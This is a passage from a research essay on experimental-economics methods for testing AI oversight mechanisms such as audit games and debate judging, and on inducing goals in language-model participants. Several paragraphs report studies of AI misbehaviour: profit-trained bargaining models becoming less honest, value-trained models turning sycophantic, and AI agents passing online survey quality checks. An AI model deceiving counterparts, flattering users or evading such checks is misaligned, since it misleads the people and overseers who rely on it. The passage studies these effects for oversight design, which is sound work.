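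Abstract wording can also make a task harder. In the Nairobi study, about 20% of participants solved a logic puzzle about cards and colours, while about 60% solved the same puzzle when it was about the drinking age in a bar. The size of the reward made no significant difference to either figure. An experimenter who finds that people audit badly under neutral instructions should therefore test a version in ordinary language before attributing the result to the mechanism.

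### Paying a judge for a probability

In a debate between AI systems, and in many other oversight mechanisms, a person has to judge whether an answer is correct. A stated probability is more informative than a yes or no, and an experimenter who knows the truth can pay for its accuracy. Suppose the judge reports a probability *r* that the answer is correct and receives $10 × (1 − error²), where the error is 1 − *r* if the answer is correct and *r* if it is wrong. A judge who believes the probability is 0.7 expects to earn

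10 × [1 − 0.7(1 − *r*)² − 0.3*r*²] = 7.90 − 10(*r* − 0.7)².

| Report | Pay if the answer is correct | Pay if it is wrong | Expected pay at a belief of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $7.50 | $7.50 | $7.50 |
| 0.6 | $8.40 | $6.40 | $7.80 |
| 0.7 | $9.10 | $5.10 | $7.90 |
| 0.8 | $9.60 | $3.60 | $7.80 |
| 1.0 | $10.00 | $0.00 | $7.00 |

Judges maximize their expected earnings by reporting their true belief, whatever it is. Economists call such a payment rule incentive compatible. But the incentive is weak. For a judge who believes 0.7, a report that is off by ten percentage points lowers expected earnings by only 10 cents, and a report of 0.5 lowers them by 40 cents. The reward for effort is just as small. A judge who skips the debate and reports 0.5 is certain of $7.50, while one who reads it and arrives at 0.7 expects $7.90. If the debate instead brought the judge to 0.95, reading it would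 be worth about $2. The rule therefore pays least for careful reading when a question remains doubtful, which is when oversight needs careful reading most.

The experimenter could multiply all payments by five and subtract $37.50. Reading would then be worth $2 instead of 40 cents. But a judge who honestly reported 0.7 would lose $12 whenever the answer was wrong, and laboratories can rarely collect money from participants.

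Such flat payoffs started a long dispute about auctions. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid, and laboratory participants bid more than theory predicts for risk-neutral bidders. Harrison (1989), in *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions*, argued that experimenters should measure these deviations by the expected money they cost rather than by the size of the bid. By that standard, he found the evidence too weak to reject the simple theory. Cox, Smith and Walker, whose experiments he had criticised, replied in a comment under the same title. They disputed that payoffs were the more natural data for testing a theory of bidding and objected that Harrison had reconsidered only a small part of the evidence.

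Harrison's point applies especially to the audit game, because the overseer is indifferent between auditing and not auditing at the equilibrium violation rate of 25%. Even at a rate of 20%, an overseer who audits every round earns only 0.2 less per round than one who never audits. An audit rate far from the prediction is therefore weak evidence against the theory, and a report of the experiment should state how much money the overseer gave up. Smith listed adequate pay among the auxiliary hypotheses that every experiment tests together with its theory, so a failed prediction may mean only that the pay was too low.

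Flat incentives explain why mistakes cost participants little money, but not why the mistakes would all lean the same way. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, found errors that leaned clearly in one direction. They told students at the University of Pittsburgh the probability that a computer had picked a red urn instead of a blue one, and asked them to report it back. Students were paid with a chance of winning $8, calculated from the squared error as in the example above. Because the reward was a lottery chance, an honest report was best even for people who dislike risk.

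Participants who saw the exact winning chances for each possible report made false reports 41.5% of the time. Others were told only that an honest report would maximise their chance of winning, and 21.7% of their reports were false. Providing a calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning lowered the rate from 41.5% to 32.5%, but the reduction was not statistically significant. In another treatment, participants started without the figures and saw their winning chances after each round. The share of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

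When the full figures were displayed, false reports tended towards 0.5. Someone who knows that the probability of red is 0.8 but reports 0.7 lowers their chance of winning by five percentage points if the urn is red and raises it by fifteen if it is blue. This reduces their overall chance of winning by only one point, so they give up little to improve their chances under the less likely colour. Several participants wrote that they stayed near 50% because it guaranteed a 75% chance of the prize.

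The bias can change a study's conclusion. Danz and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment on men's and women's willingness to compete. When participants did not see the payment details, men were more overconfident than women, as in the original study, and this helped explain why more men than women chose to compete. Both findings disappeared when participants saw the details.

These results qualify the idea that participants should understand exactly how their actions determine their rewards. It is probably safer to tell judges of AI output, truthfully, that honest reports pay best, and to make the formula available on request. In the Pittsburgh experiment, one participant in sixty asked for it. Urns are much simpler than debates, so the error rates may not carry over. An experimenter can measure the bias directly by including a few questions whose probabilities the judges already know.

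### The rule against deception

An instruction about pay works only if participants believe it. If the experimenter announces a binding audit rate of 0.4 but participants think there is a 50% chance that the audits are fictitious, they will respond as if the rate were 0.2, which is too low to deter violations in the example. Experimental economists therefore prohibit lying to participants. Smith, as quoted by Gneezy, gave the simpler reason that "it is immoral." The field's main journal, *Experimental Economics*, does not consider papers that involve deception.

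The rule is also meant to protect other researchers, whose participants may have been in earlier studies. Jamison, Karlan and Schechter tested this in *To Deceive or Not to Deceive* (2008) by deceiving some participants, telling them so afterwards, and inviting them to a later study. According to Gneezy, significantly fewer of the deceived participants came back, and many of those who did behaved differently. Gneezy also cites a review by Ortmann and Hertwig, who agreed that people become suspicious after being deceived but found little evidence that deception damages a laboratory's reputation more widely.

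*What is considered deception in experimental economics?* (Charness, Samek and van de Ven, 2022) describes a consensus against giving participants false information, but "gray areas" around omissions and misleading wording. An experimenter can therefore plant faults in a set of reports and tell auditors that some reports contain planted faults, without saying which ones. Judges in a debate can hear false arguments if they know that one side may be arguing for a wrong answer. Telling a participant that a language model is a person would break the rule against false information.

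Experimenters sometimes need participants to treat a program as they would a person. To achieve this, Eckel and Wilson told participants that some of their opponents were simulated, had them play against both simulated and real opponents, and paid them only for the games against real people.

Gneezy would keep the strict rule against deception in physical laboratories but ban only outright lies online, where participants also take part in psychology studies that deceive them and cannot tell which norm applies. Relaxing the rule seems risky for tests of audits and fines, because the treatment in those tests consists of the announced consequences. If online participants are already sceptical, the experimenter has more reason to show them that the consequences are real, for example by paying out after a practice round.

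### Participants who hand the task to a model

A newer problem in online sessions is that participants may pass the work to a language model. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) tested how well this would work by giving 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic eight "real-effort" tasks, which economists use to measure how hard people work. Each model saw a screenshot of the task page and attempted each task 20 times, and only exact answers counted.

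| Task | Average accuracy of the 23 models |
|---|---|
| Add three numbers | 100% |
| Find the two numbers in a grid that sum to 10 | 97.6% |
| Decode digits into letters with a key | 94.1% |
| Continue a number sequence | 90.0% |
| Transcribe distorted text | 77.4% |
| Copy a string of slashes, brackets and spaces | 37.0% |
| Count the zeros in a table of 150 digits | 27.2% |
| Solve a 6 × 6 sudoku | 25.0% |

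The averages make the last three tasks look safer than they are. A participant who chose the best model for each task would have got at least 75% right on every task and 93.1% overall. The researchers also limited each answer to two minutes and 2,048 tokens (short pieces of text), including the model's reasoning. These limits probably lowered the models' scores most on sudoku. The newest models tested dated from March 2026, and newer releases had nearly always done better than earlier ones.

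Participants paid for correct answers could profit by having a language model do the work. Twenty attempts at a task cost less than 40 cents on average, even with the most expensive model. At a typical rate of 25 cents per correct answer, using any of the models would have yielded a profit of $2.66 to $3.92 per task. Similarly, a debate judge who stands to gain 40 cents from twenty minutes of reading could instead paste the transcript into a model for a few cents. The experimenter would then record the model's verdict as evidence about human oversight. Higher pay, the usual remedy for weak dominance, would also make this kind of cheating more profitable.

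Estimates of how often this happens vary with what researchers count. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes a pilot study on Prolific, a company that recruits participants for online research, in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question, though some may have had innocent reasons. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from twelve companies, but 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth. Prolific funded that study and built the detection tool it used.

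Prolific's chief executive, Bradley, also reports low rates in *AI agent debate*, with fully automated agents at or below 1% on every type of platform tested except Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. However, when his team sent real agents through the same survey, the agents did as well as the average person or better on nearly every check. Low detection rates are less reassuring if agents can pass ordinary quality checks. The figures may all be roughly right, since people who paste one question into a chatbot are not automated agents and are probably much more common.

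Belotti and colleagues propose three defences. They recommend perceptual tasks such as counting zeros, though the best model already scored 85% on that task. They also suggest comparing performance with and without pay, because a bonus offered in the prompt did not affect the models' accuracy. This comparison is of limited use because people's performance often doesn't respond to pay either, and a person who uses a model may do so more when the pay is higher. Their last suggestion is to look for the learning and fatigue that people show over a session. Other researchers who tried something similar had taken response-time patterns as signs of bots, but their paper *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* concedes that this evidence was insufficient, and then demonstrates bots completing three standard tasks.

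Recruitment companies also sell tools that detect AI-written answers. Prolific's *Introducing authenticity checks* states that when its check flags an answer as AI-written, the flag is correct 98.7% of the time. That figure accounts for false accusations but not for the AI-written answers the check misses. Deterrence is another possibility, and Kuruvila, Naidu and Song (2026), in *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, registered a trial of technical barriers, moral appeals and penalties with about 3,000 participants, due to run until the end of 2026.

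Until such results are in, a supervised room with locked-down computers is the most dependable protection for experiments about unaided people. It is expensive, so an experimenter might run a smaller supervised sample alongside the online one and check that the treatment effect is similar in both. If overseers will have a language model's help in deployment, an experiment that bans models would test the wrong situation. The experimenter can instead give every participant the same model and log what they ask it.

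## Setting the motives of language models

Smith's derivation depends on the experimenter paying participants in cash that they want. A language model has no bank account and nothing to spend money on after the session, so an experimenter has to motivate it in another way. The experimenter can state a goal in the prompt, promise a reward, use outcomes that the model already appears to prefer, or train a preference into it. An instructed value is a goal stated in the prompt with no reward attached.

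### Stating a goal

Most experimenters write the payoffs into the prompt and ask the model to maximise them, but this doesn't always work. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o played a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which the second player sees the first player's choice before responding. GPT-4o cooperated as first player 97% of the time, compared with 30% for people in an earlier study, and changing the payoffs made almost no difference. It still cooperated at high rates when the prompt described it as purely self-interested. OpenAI's small reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini almost never cooperated, even without that description.

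In another game, GPT-4o did follow a selfish instruction. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) gave groups of three models either a cooperative or a selfish personality and let them contribute to a shared pool. With the selfish personality, GPT-4o contributed nothing in either English or Vietnamese. It is unclear whether the wording or the game made the difference, so an experimenter can't assume that an instruction that works in one game will work in another.

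The right instruction also depends on the model's role. *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents* reports that Kitadai and colleagues had models play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split of some money and the other can reject it, leaving both with little or nothing. It says the results were closer to human ones when the prompt stated what participants would receive but did not tell them to maximise profit. Telling a model to maximise profit is therefore a poor choice when it stands in for a person, because people who receive money in an experiment still care about fairness.

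### Promising a reward

Promises of money have had little effect. The bonus that Belotti and colleagues offered, described in the previous section, did not change accuracy. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a prompt about money on Mistral 7B, a small open model. The model's self-reported motivation before the task rose from 81.0 to 85.0, but its performance score fell slightly, from 5.11 to 5.01. A model's report that it feels motivated is therefore poor evidence that an incentive works.

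*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) distinguishes incentives that change the payoff rule, such as a penalty subtracted from the model's score, from sentences that only restate a goal the model already has. The restatements had almost no effect on behaviour in the four tasks that included them. In the audit game, "a caught violation costs 12 points" is part of the payoff rule. The fine and the points are only text to the model, but the fine changes which action earns the most points. Adding "your score is extremely important" does not change which action is best.

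### Using preferences the model already shows

Models make consistent choices between outcomes, so an experimenter might use the outcomes they choose as rewards. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this idea on seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4 mini. The researchers first had each model choose repeatedly between two outcomes of the same kind, such as saving different numbers of animals of different species from death. Other outcomes concerned religions, nationalities and political policies. From these choices they estimated a utility *u* for each outcome; the larger *u*ᵢ − *u*ⱼ, the more likely the model is to choose *i* over *j*. On average, the estimates correctly predicted 94.4% of choices not used in the estimation.

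Zhou and Ackerman then offered the outcomes as prizes. The models wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts and technical incident reports, and translated Chinese texts into English. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. They wrote two versions of each prompt, one with a prize from the top third of that model's ranking and one with a prize from the bottom third. Three language models judged each pair of texts by majority vote, without seeing the prizes. Across 8,400 pairs, texts written for the preferred prize won 51.2% of the comparisons that were not ties.

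| Comparison | Share won by the first version | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred prize against dispreferred prize | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Exhortation to do well against no exhortation | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful prize against no prize | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |
| Preferred prize against the prompt without exhortation | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |

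The exhortation stressed the importance of the competition and the need to perform well. It had a clear effect in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the preferred prize had no clear effect in any. The exhortation also easily beat the ordinary prompt, which the preferred prize did not, so the models could produce better texts and the judges could recognise them. Larger differences in utility didn't make the prize more effective, and neither did letting the models reason before they wrote essays. The exhortation also made the texts longer, by 66 words on average for incident reports, and the judges tended to favour longer texts. Some of the 76.8% may therefore reflect length, although the essays also improved in depth of argument and coherence.

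These results show that a consistent ranking of outcomes is not enough for induced value. A model that picks the outcome it ranks higher meets something like Smith's condition of nonsatiation, but that outcome may not motivate it to do any work. An experimenter who promised an auditor model a donation to its favourite cause would have no reason to expect more careful audits.

However, many economic experiments require a choice rather than effort. Smith's buyer chooses a quantity, and the agent in the audit game chooses between two actions. A model might well choose the action that leads directly to an outcome it prefers, as the models did in the first stage of the study. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and their refusals, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Preferred outcomes might therefore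 work as payoffs in a simple game, but this needs testing first. The audit game also needs outcomes whose values are in the ratio −12 to 0 to 4, and utilities estimated from noisy choices between pairs are an unreliable basis for setting these ratios.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences of this kind do not serve as incentives, which is slightly too strong. The interval does not rule out a small effect, the models may not have believed in the sponsor, and the study did not include the newest frontier models. The models also did not simply ignore the text about consequences. They wrote worse when success would fund something harmful, probably because developers had trained them to avoid such causes.

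### Removing and enlarging the stakes

Multiplying every payoff in the audit game by ten does not change the audit rate at which a violation stops raising expected points, which is 40/(0.8 × 160) = 0.3125. A model that follows the instruction to maximise its average points should therefore behave the same at any scale. Larger stakes may make people more attentive, but a change in a model's behaviour suggests that it is misreading the numbers or weighing something besides the stated goal.

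Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, had four models divide 100 points between two assets in each of 25 rounds, with an even chance that either asset would be the one to pay out. They scored each set of choices from 0 to 1 for how consistent it was with maximising some utility function. When they removed the payment scheme from the prompt, GPT-4o's score fell by only 0.004, and the other models' scores did not change substantially. When they multiplied the stakes by 10, 100 and 1,000, the score of Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, fell from 0.980 to 0.932, 0.899 and 0.802.

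The tiny first effect does not show that the stated goal is unimportant. A participant who maximises average earnings by always putting everything into the asset with the higher return scores 1, and so does one who avoids all risk by always equalising the two possible payouts. A model could therefore switch from one goal to the other without any change in its score. The prompt without payment also replaced the instruction to maximise the payoff with an instruction to choose what the model liked most, so the comparison changed the goal and the payment together.

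Huynh and colleagues scaled the payoffs in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma by 0.1, 1 and 10. GPT-4o became more selfish as the stakes shrank, and Mistral Large became more selfish as they grew. Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no clear pattern, and with the smallest payoffs in Vietnamese it apparently tried to maximise its penalties. However, Huynh and colleagues order the payoffs as rewards when describing their method but treat them as penalties in their results. The action labelled defection is selfish if the payoffs are penalties but cooperative if they are rewards, so the study is weak evidence about stakes. It does show why an experimenter should check how a model interprets the payoff table.

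Stable behaviour at every payoff scale can also be misleading. Lu and colleagues raised the stated value of a point from $0.50 to $5,000 and saw no change in GPT-4o's choices. Theory predicts this for a player who maximises points, but GPT-4o had also ignored changes in the relative payoffs, which should have affected its choices. A test of scale is informative only alongside a test in which the best action changes.

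Some more recent models do react to the size of the stakes. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a sure amount and a 50/50 gamble, and found the sure amount at which each model switched. As the gamble's average value rose from $10 to $10 million, the share of that value Claude Sonnet 5 would give up for certainty rose from about 10% to 24%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share rose from zero to about 8%. Two smaller open models stayed close to risk-neutral throughout.

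In another part of the study, nine models gambled with abstract tokens, and the researchers then attached consequences to the tokens. The final number of tokens would determine how many extra processor cores an AI system received, how strongly its developers would steer it towards helpful behaviour, or how much money a person received, at $10 per token. All the models except GPT-5.6 responded to at least one of these consequences, and 18 of the 20 statistically reliable shifts were towards caution.

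The shifts show that a described consequence can change a model's choices, but not that the model wants processor cores. Adding consequences to strengthen an incentive can also mislead the experimenter. In the audit game, a model made more cautious by the described stakes would comply at audit rates too low to deter a model that maximises average points. The experimenter might then credit the audits with an effect that came from the description.

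### Making promises that a model can believe

Mikaelson and colleagues did not try to convince the models that anyone would deliver the cores or the money, and they take no position on whether the models treated the consequences as real. A model would have good reasons to doubt such promises. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* points out that people routinely lie to AI systems in tests and that developers control much of what the systems see and believe. It builds on Lukas Finnveden's proposal that AI companies adopt a policy stating when they intend to be honest with AI systems. Such a policy helps only if the model believes the company has adopted it. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* adds that moral reasons for keeping promises could make the policy more credible.

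Even an honest experimenter may find the promise hard to keep. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* asks whether the other party is a single conversation or something that lasts longer. If it is a conversation that ends with the experiment, the experimenter cannot reward it later. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends deals that people can verifiably complete in the near term. In a laboratory, the experimenter could reward the model after a practice round with something it can use in the same session, such as extra searches before its next decision. The model could then observe that the experimenter delivers rewards, although the reward might still not motivate it.

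An experimenter can test whether credibility matters by comparing a promised reward with the same reward described as hypothetical. If the model behaves the same way in both cases, its choices don't depend on believing the promise. The hypothetical version is then preferable, because a promise the experimenter doesn't intend to keep is a false statement. Reports of such promises may also enter the training data of later models and make them harder to convince, much as deceived human participants can become suspicious of the next study.

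### Training a preference from games

Training changes the model itself, so the model does not need to believe a promise. Lu and colleagues built their training data from sequential prisoner's dilemmas that they had solved in advance. In one of these games, each player receives 81 if both cooperate and 38 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 90 and the cooperator receives 34. They assumed that opponents behave like the people in the earlier study, so first players cooperate 33% of the time, and second players cooperate 28% of the time after cooperation and 11% after defection.

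They created one version of GPT-4o to maximise its own average payoff. As second player, this version should always defect, since 90 is more than 81 and 38 is more than 34. As first player, its average payoffs are

cooperate: 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.16
defect: 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.72.

The correct answer is therefore to cooperate when moving first and defect when moving second. The training example contains the calculation as well as the answer.

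The other version follows a moral rule based on Kant's idea that people should act as they would want everyone to act. It maximises

(1 − κ) × (average payoff against the expected opponent) + κ × (average payoff if the opponent used the same strategy),

with κ = 0.5. In the same game, the selfish strategy scores 0.5 × 51.2 + 0.5 × 62 = 56.6. Cooperating first and returning the other player's cooperation scores 0.5 × 49.7 + 0.5 × 81 = 65.3, so the moral version should do that. Each version learned from 400 examples with different payoffs. In four-fifths of them, other motives such as altruism or a dislike of inequality would have produced a different answer, which helped to separate the intended motive from its rivals.

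The training changed behaviour a lot but did not fully give the models the intended goals. The self-interested version never cooperated as second player, whereas the original GPT-4o had nearly always returned cooperation. But the self-interested version cooperated every time it moved first. In a game with payoffs of 90, 45, 15 and 10, its stated beliefs implied an average payoff of 27.5 from cooperating and about 50 from defecting. Lu and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too many games in which the first player should cooperate. From the two versions' choices, they estimated the weight κ at 0.17 for the self-interested version (target 0) and 0.41 for the moral version (target 0.5).

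Transfer to other games was also mixed. In the ultimatum game with the most unequal offer, the responder can accept 15 points or reject and receive 10. The self-interested version always rejected, which earned it less. In a simulated market with two sellers, the competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price 1.93. Under a prompt that stressed long-run profit, the original GPT-4o set the highest prices and the moral version the lowest, but all prices were above the competitive level. Each pairing had only three runs per prompt. Chen, Hansen and Lu's *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* describes the self-interested sellers as settling at the monopoly price, while the longer paper reports only moderately raised prices, so the exact level is uncertain.

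Some changes had little to do with games. According to Chen and colleagues, the moral version's score for resisting attempts to bypass its safety rules rose from 0.22 to 0.84, and its accuracy on a test of social bias rose from 0.72 to 0.97. Its tendency to invent facts did not change. Although these improvements are welcome in a product, they complicate an experiment because the trained participant differs from the original in more than its goal. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, found similar side effects when they trained eight open models on values such as honesty and curiosity. Training on one value also changed how often the models expressed others, and training on any of the values made them more validating and sycophantic towards users.

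An experimenter can also reward a model's results during training, as Agarwal and colleagues did with their solver and auditor. This is the closest analogue to payment, since the reward directly shapes later behaviour. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, models trained this way on their bargaining profits became stronger bargainers but less honest ones, and training both sides together reduced their total gains. A designer should expect the same from deployed agents if their developers train them for profit. Trained participants are then the right ones to test. Otherwise, a stated goal is cheaper and easier to change.

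### Checking a stated goal before the main experiment

The checks should start with comprehension. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) tested twenty changes to the prompt for a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Changes in what the models wrote about the auction did not correspond to changes in how they bid. A model that repeats the rules correctly may therefore still misapply them. A better check is to ask for specific payoffs, such as what the agent receives if it commits a violation and the overseer catches it. The correct answer is −12, and a model that treats penalties as rewards will probably get it wrong.

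Next, the experimenter should test whether the model follows its assigned goal when there is no other player to reason about. In the audit game, software can replace the overseer and audit at an announced rate *a*. A violation then earns the agent 4 − 12.8*a* on average, and compliance earns 0. The experimenter first instructs the model to maximise the agent's own points, then reruns the task with the instruction to maximise the overseer's points. A violation always reduces the overseer's points, so the model should always comply under the second instruction.

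| Announced audit rate | Agent's average gain from a violation | Goal: agent's points | Goal: overseer's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.72 | violate | comply |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | violate | comply |
| 0.40 | −1.12 | comply | comply |
| 0.60 | −3.68 | comply | comply |

A model that complies in every row under both goals is not following the first goal. It may have misunderstood the task, or its training may make it reluctant to choose anything called a violation. Replacing "comply" and "violate" with neutral labels can distinguish these explanations. If the model then chooses as the table predicts, the word "violate" had given it a motive beyond its assigned goal, as the name "wheat" might for a person. That motive belongs in the experiment if the question is how this model will behave in a real audit, where a violation will be recognizable as one.

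The experimenter should then repeat the task with different wordings, orders of options and scales of payoff, none of which should change the predictions. Mikaelson and colleagues did this for their token gamble with 68 rewritten or extended prompts. The switching points of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 barely changed, but Claude Opus 5's shifted by as much as 1.5 tokens, on a gamble worth 10 on average, depending on whether the prompt showed the sure amounts together or one at a time. Models may be stable in a simple gamble because they calculate averages, and the same models could be less steady where the calculation is harder. The experimenter should therefore run these variations on the game's own payoffs, fix the prompt and the pass mark before the main experiment begins, and report any models that failed.

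The report should state the goal as part of the result, as in "when instructed to maximise its own points, the model committed violations in 25% of rounds." Without the opening condition, the sentence would be a claim about the model's own motives, which the experiment did not measure. The condition matters little for a delegate, since its user will also state a goal in a prompt, but it is a serious limit for a target model. Instructed value tests whether a mechanism works on agents that have the stated goal, and it gives little evidence about agents whose goals are unknown. For example, a fine in points may deter a model told to collect points but have no effect on one whose goal is to finish its task.

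A designer can reduce this gap by running the mechanism under several goals, such as earning points, completing the task whatever the consequences, and harming the overseer. If audits fail under one of these goals, the designer has found a type of agent that the mechanism cannot control. An agent with an untested goal may still defeat the audits even if they succeed under every goal tested. The designer should also run the mechanism with the model's deployment prompt and no added goal. The model's own motives can then affect the result, even though the experiment cannot identify them.

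## Checking the set-up against experiments with known results

If the models have passed the checks in the previous section and announced audits still fail to deter violations in the audit game, the mechanism may be bad. But the models may also play badly under rules that work well for people, or the software may end rounds too early. These explanations are hard to tell apart with a new mechanism, because nobody knows what the result should have been. The experimenter should therefore first run an older experiment with an established human result, using the same models and software. If people reach a good outcome under those rules and the models do not, the fault lies with the models or the software.

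### Smith's market with language models

For markets, the obvious choice is the double auction, which works well with human traders. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* repeats the first market in Smith's 1962 paper. It has eleven buyers, with reservation values from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents, and eleven sellers with costs at the same eleven amounts. Each trader can trade one unit per round, for five rounds. At a price of $2.00, six buyers can afford to buy and six sellers can afford to sell, so theory predicts six trades at that price. The largest total gain is

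(3.25 − 0.75) + (3.00 − 1.00) + (2.75 − 1.25) + (2.50 − 1.50) + (2.25 − 1.75) + (2.00 − 2.00) = 7.50.

The first three terms add up to 6.00, so if only the three best-placed buyers and the three best-placed sellers trade, efficiency is already 6.00/7.50 = 80%, although half of the predicted trades are missing. A fourth trade can raise efficiency to 93% and a fifth to 100%, while the sixth adds nothing. An efficiency of 80% therefore sounds better than it is, so a report should also give the number of trades and the prices.

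At each step, the software picks a random trader who has not yet traded in that round, and the trader may post an offer. A new bid must beat the highest bid so far, and a new ask must beat the lowest ask. A bid that reaches the lowest ask becomes a trade at the ask price, and an ask that reaches the highest bid becomes a trade at the bid price. The round ends after at most 300 steps. Traders see their own value or cost, the best current offers and the history of all offers, and their prompt includes an instruction to maximise profit. All 22 traders in a market are copies of one model, and each model played ten markets.

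The table shows averages by round. Price dispersion is Smith's measure, the standard deviation of prices around $2.00 as a percentage of $2.00.

| Traders | Measure | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | Efficiency | 79% | 86% | 89% | 89% | 91% |
| | Trades | 5.5 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.8 | 6.2 |
| | Price dispersion | 27.6 | 18.2 | 12.6 | 13.6 | 11.7 |
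| GPT-5.4 | Efficiency | 47% | 59% | 56% | 36% | 67% |
| | Trades | 2.6 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| | Price dispersion | 20.1 | 22.1 | 18.6 | 18.8 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Efficiency | 83% | 70% | 66% | 58% | 72% |
| | Trades | 5.4 | 4.6 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| | Price dispersion | 24.7 | 20.6 | 25.7 | 20.9 | 28.1 |
| People (Smith, 1962) | Trades | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| | Price dispersion | 11.8 | 8.1 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 3.5 |

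Only GPT-5.4 mini, the smallest of the three models, moved towards the equilibrium as people do. GPT-5.4 did worst. In round 4 it averaged 2.2 trades, which could have yielded at most 64% of the gains. It realised 36%, so the market lost gains both because traders made too few trades and because the best-placed traders did not always make them.

The individual offers explain much of this. Most improvements were of one cent, the smallest amount that beats the current best offer. This protects the trader's profit if a deal follows, but it leaves little time for deals. GPT-5.4 mostly waited until the gap between the best bid and the best ask had almost closed, while Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted gaps of about 50 cents. As a seller, GPT-5.4 mini improved by one cent more than 90% of the time, but as a buyer it raised the best bid by more than 25 cents in nearly 40% of its improvements. Values and costs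 mirror each other in this market, so the difference must come from the model, and testing it only as a buyer would have given the wrong idea of how it sells.

Chupilkin's double auction, described in the first section, gave each trader one turn per period, which ruled out a long series of one-cent steps. The larger model did better there, with GPT-5 reaching 89.1% efficiency and GPT-5 mini 80.4%. These are earlier versions and the market was smaller, so the reversal may have other causes. Still, programs described as "double auctions" differ too much to assume that a result from one will hold in another.

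### How good the human benchmark is

*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* concludes that the models are at best partly suited to the double auction. The human figures behind this conclusion come from a single session, which Smith ran in a classroom without paying anyone. That session can't show how much human results vary, whereas the ten markets run with each model give a fair idea of the models' variation. In Smith's other markets, dispersion in the last period before he changed anything ranged from 0.6 to 13.2. GPT-5.4 mini's dispersion of 11.7 falls inside that range, although those markets had different values and costs and some had different rules.

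Smith's paper gives no efficiency figures, but we can partly reconstruct them from his counts of who traded. Period 5 had six trades, and nobody traded who should have stayed out, so efficiency was 100%. Period 4 had seven trades, with one buyer and one seller too many. All prices in the session lay between $1.70 and $2.25, so if nobody traded at a loss, the extra buyer had a value of $1.75 and the extra seller a cost of $2.25. Including this pair reduced the total gain by 50 cents, which made efficiency 93%. In each of the first three periods, five of the six best-placed traders on each side made a deal, so efficiency was between 67% and 100%, depending on who missed out. GPT-5.4 mini's efficiency of 89% and 91% in the last two rounds was therefore not far below that of the human session, and the two differed mainly in prices.

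The instructions also differed. Smith told buyers to be willing to pay their full limit rather than go without, and he gave sellers the equivalent instruction. The models' prompt mentioned only profit, with no instruction on how to weigh a better price against the risk of making no deal. GPT-5.4's reluctance to close deals may partly result from following that prompt literally.

Rounds also ended differently than in Smith's experiments. Smith let trading run until offers no longer led to deals, and he called for final bids before closing. The models were told that the number of orders was capped, but not what the cap was, and they got no warning near the end. At one cent per step, a gap of $1.00 takes 100 steps to close. If such a gap opened before every trade, 300 steps would allow three trades, about as many as GPT-5.4 made. The paper concedes that a higher cap might produce more trades,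 but replies that slow convergence is itself a problem because the market is inefficient in the meantime. That is a good reply if deployed agents will trade under a similar limit, but a weaker one if the limit is only a programmer's choice, since a computer may run 300 steps very quickly. Running the market again with a cap of 1,000 steps, and separately with a final call, would show how much of the loss is due to the cap.

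### Random traders as a control

When language models do poorly in an experiment with known results, the cause could be the models or the software. Running random traders in the same software can show which. Gode and Sunder's random bidders, which could not trade at a loss, were almost as efficient as people. If such bidders also do well in the experimenter's software, then the software allows efficient trade and the poor result comes from the models. If they do badly, the experimenter should check for a programming error or a cap that is too low before attributing the result to the models.

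Random traders do well in Smith's market for two reasons. First, the buyers who should trade are much more likely to make an attractive bid, even without any skill. A buyer with a value of $3.25 who bids at random between zero and that value has a 38% chance of bidding above $2.00. The chance is 11% for a buyer with a value of $2.25 and zero for one with a value of $1.75. Second, mistakes tend to cost little. If a seller with a cost of $2.25 replaces one with a cost of $1.75, the market loses 50 cents out of a possible $7.50.

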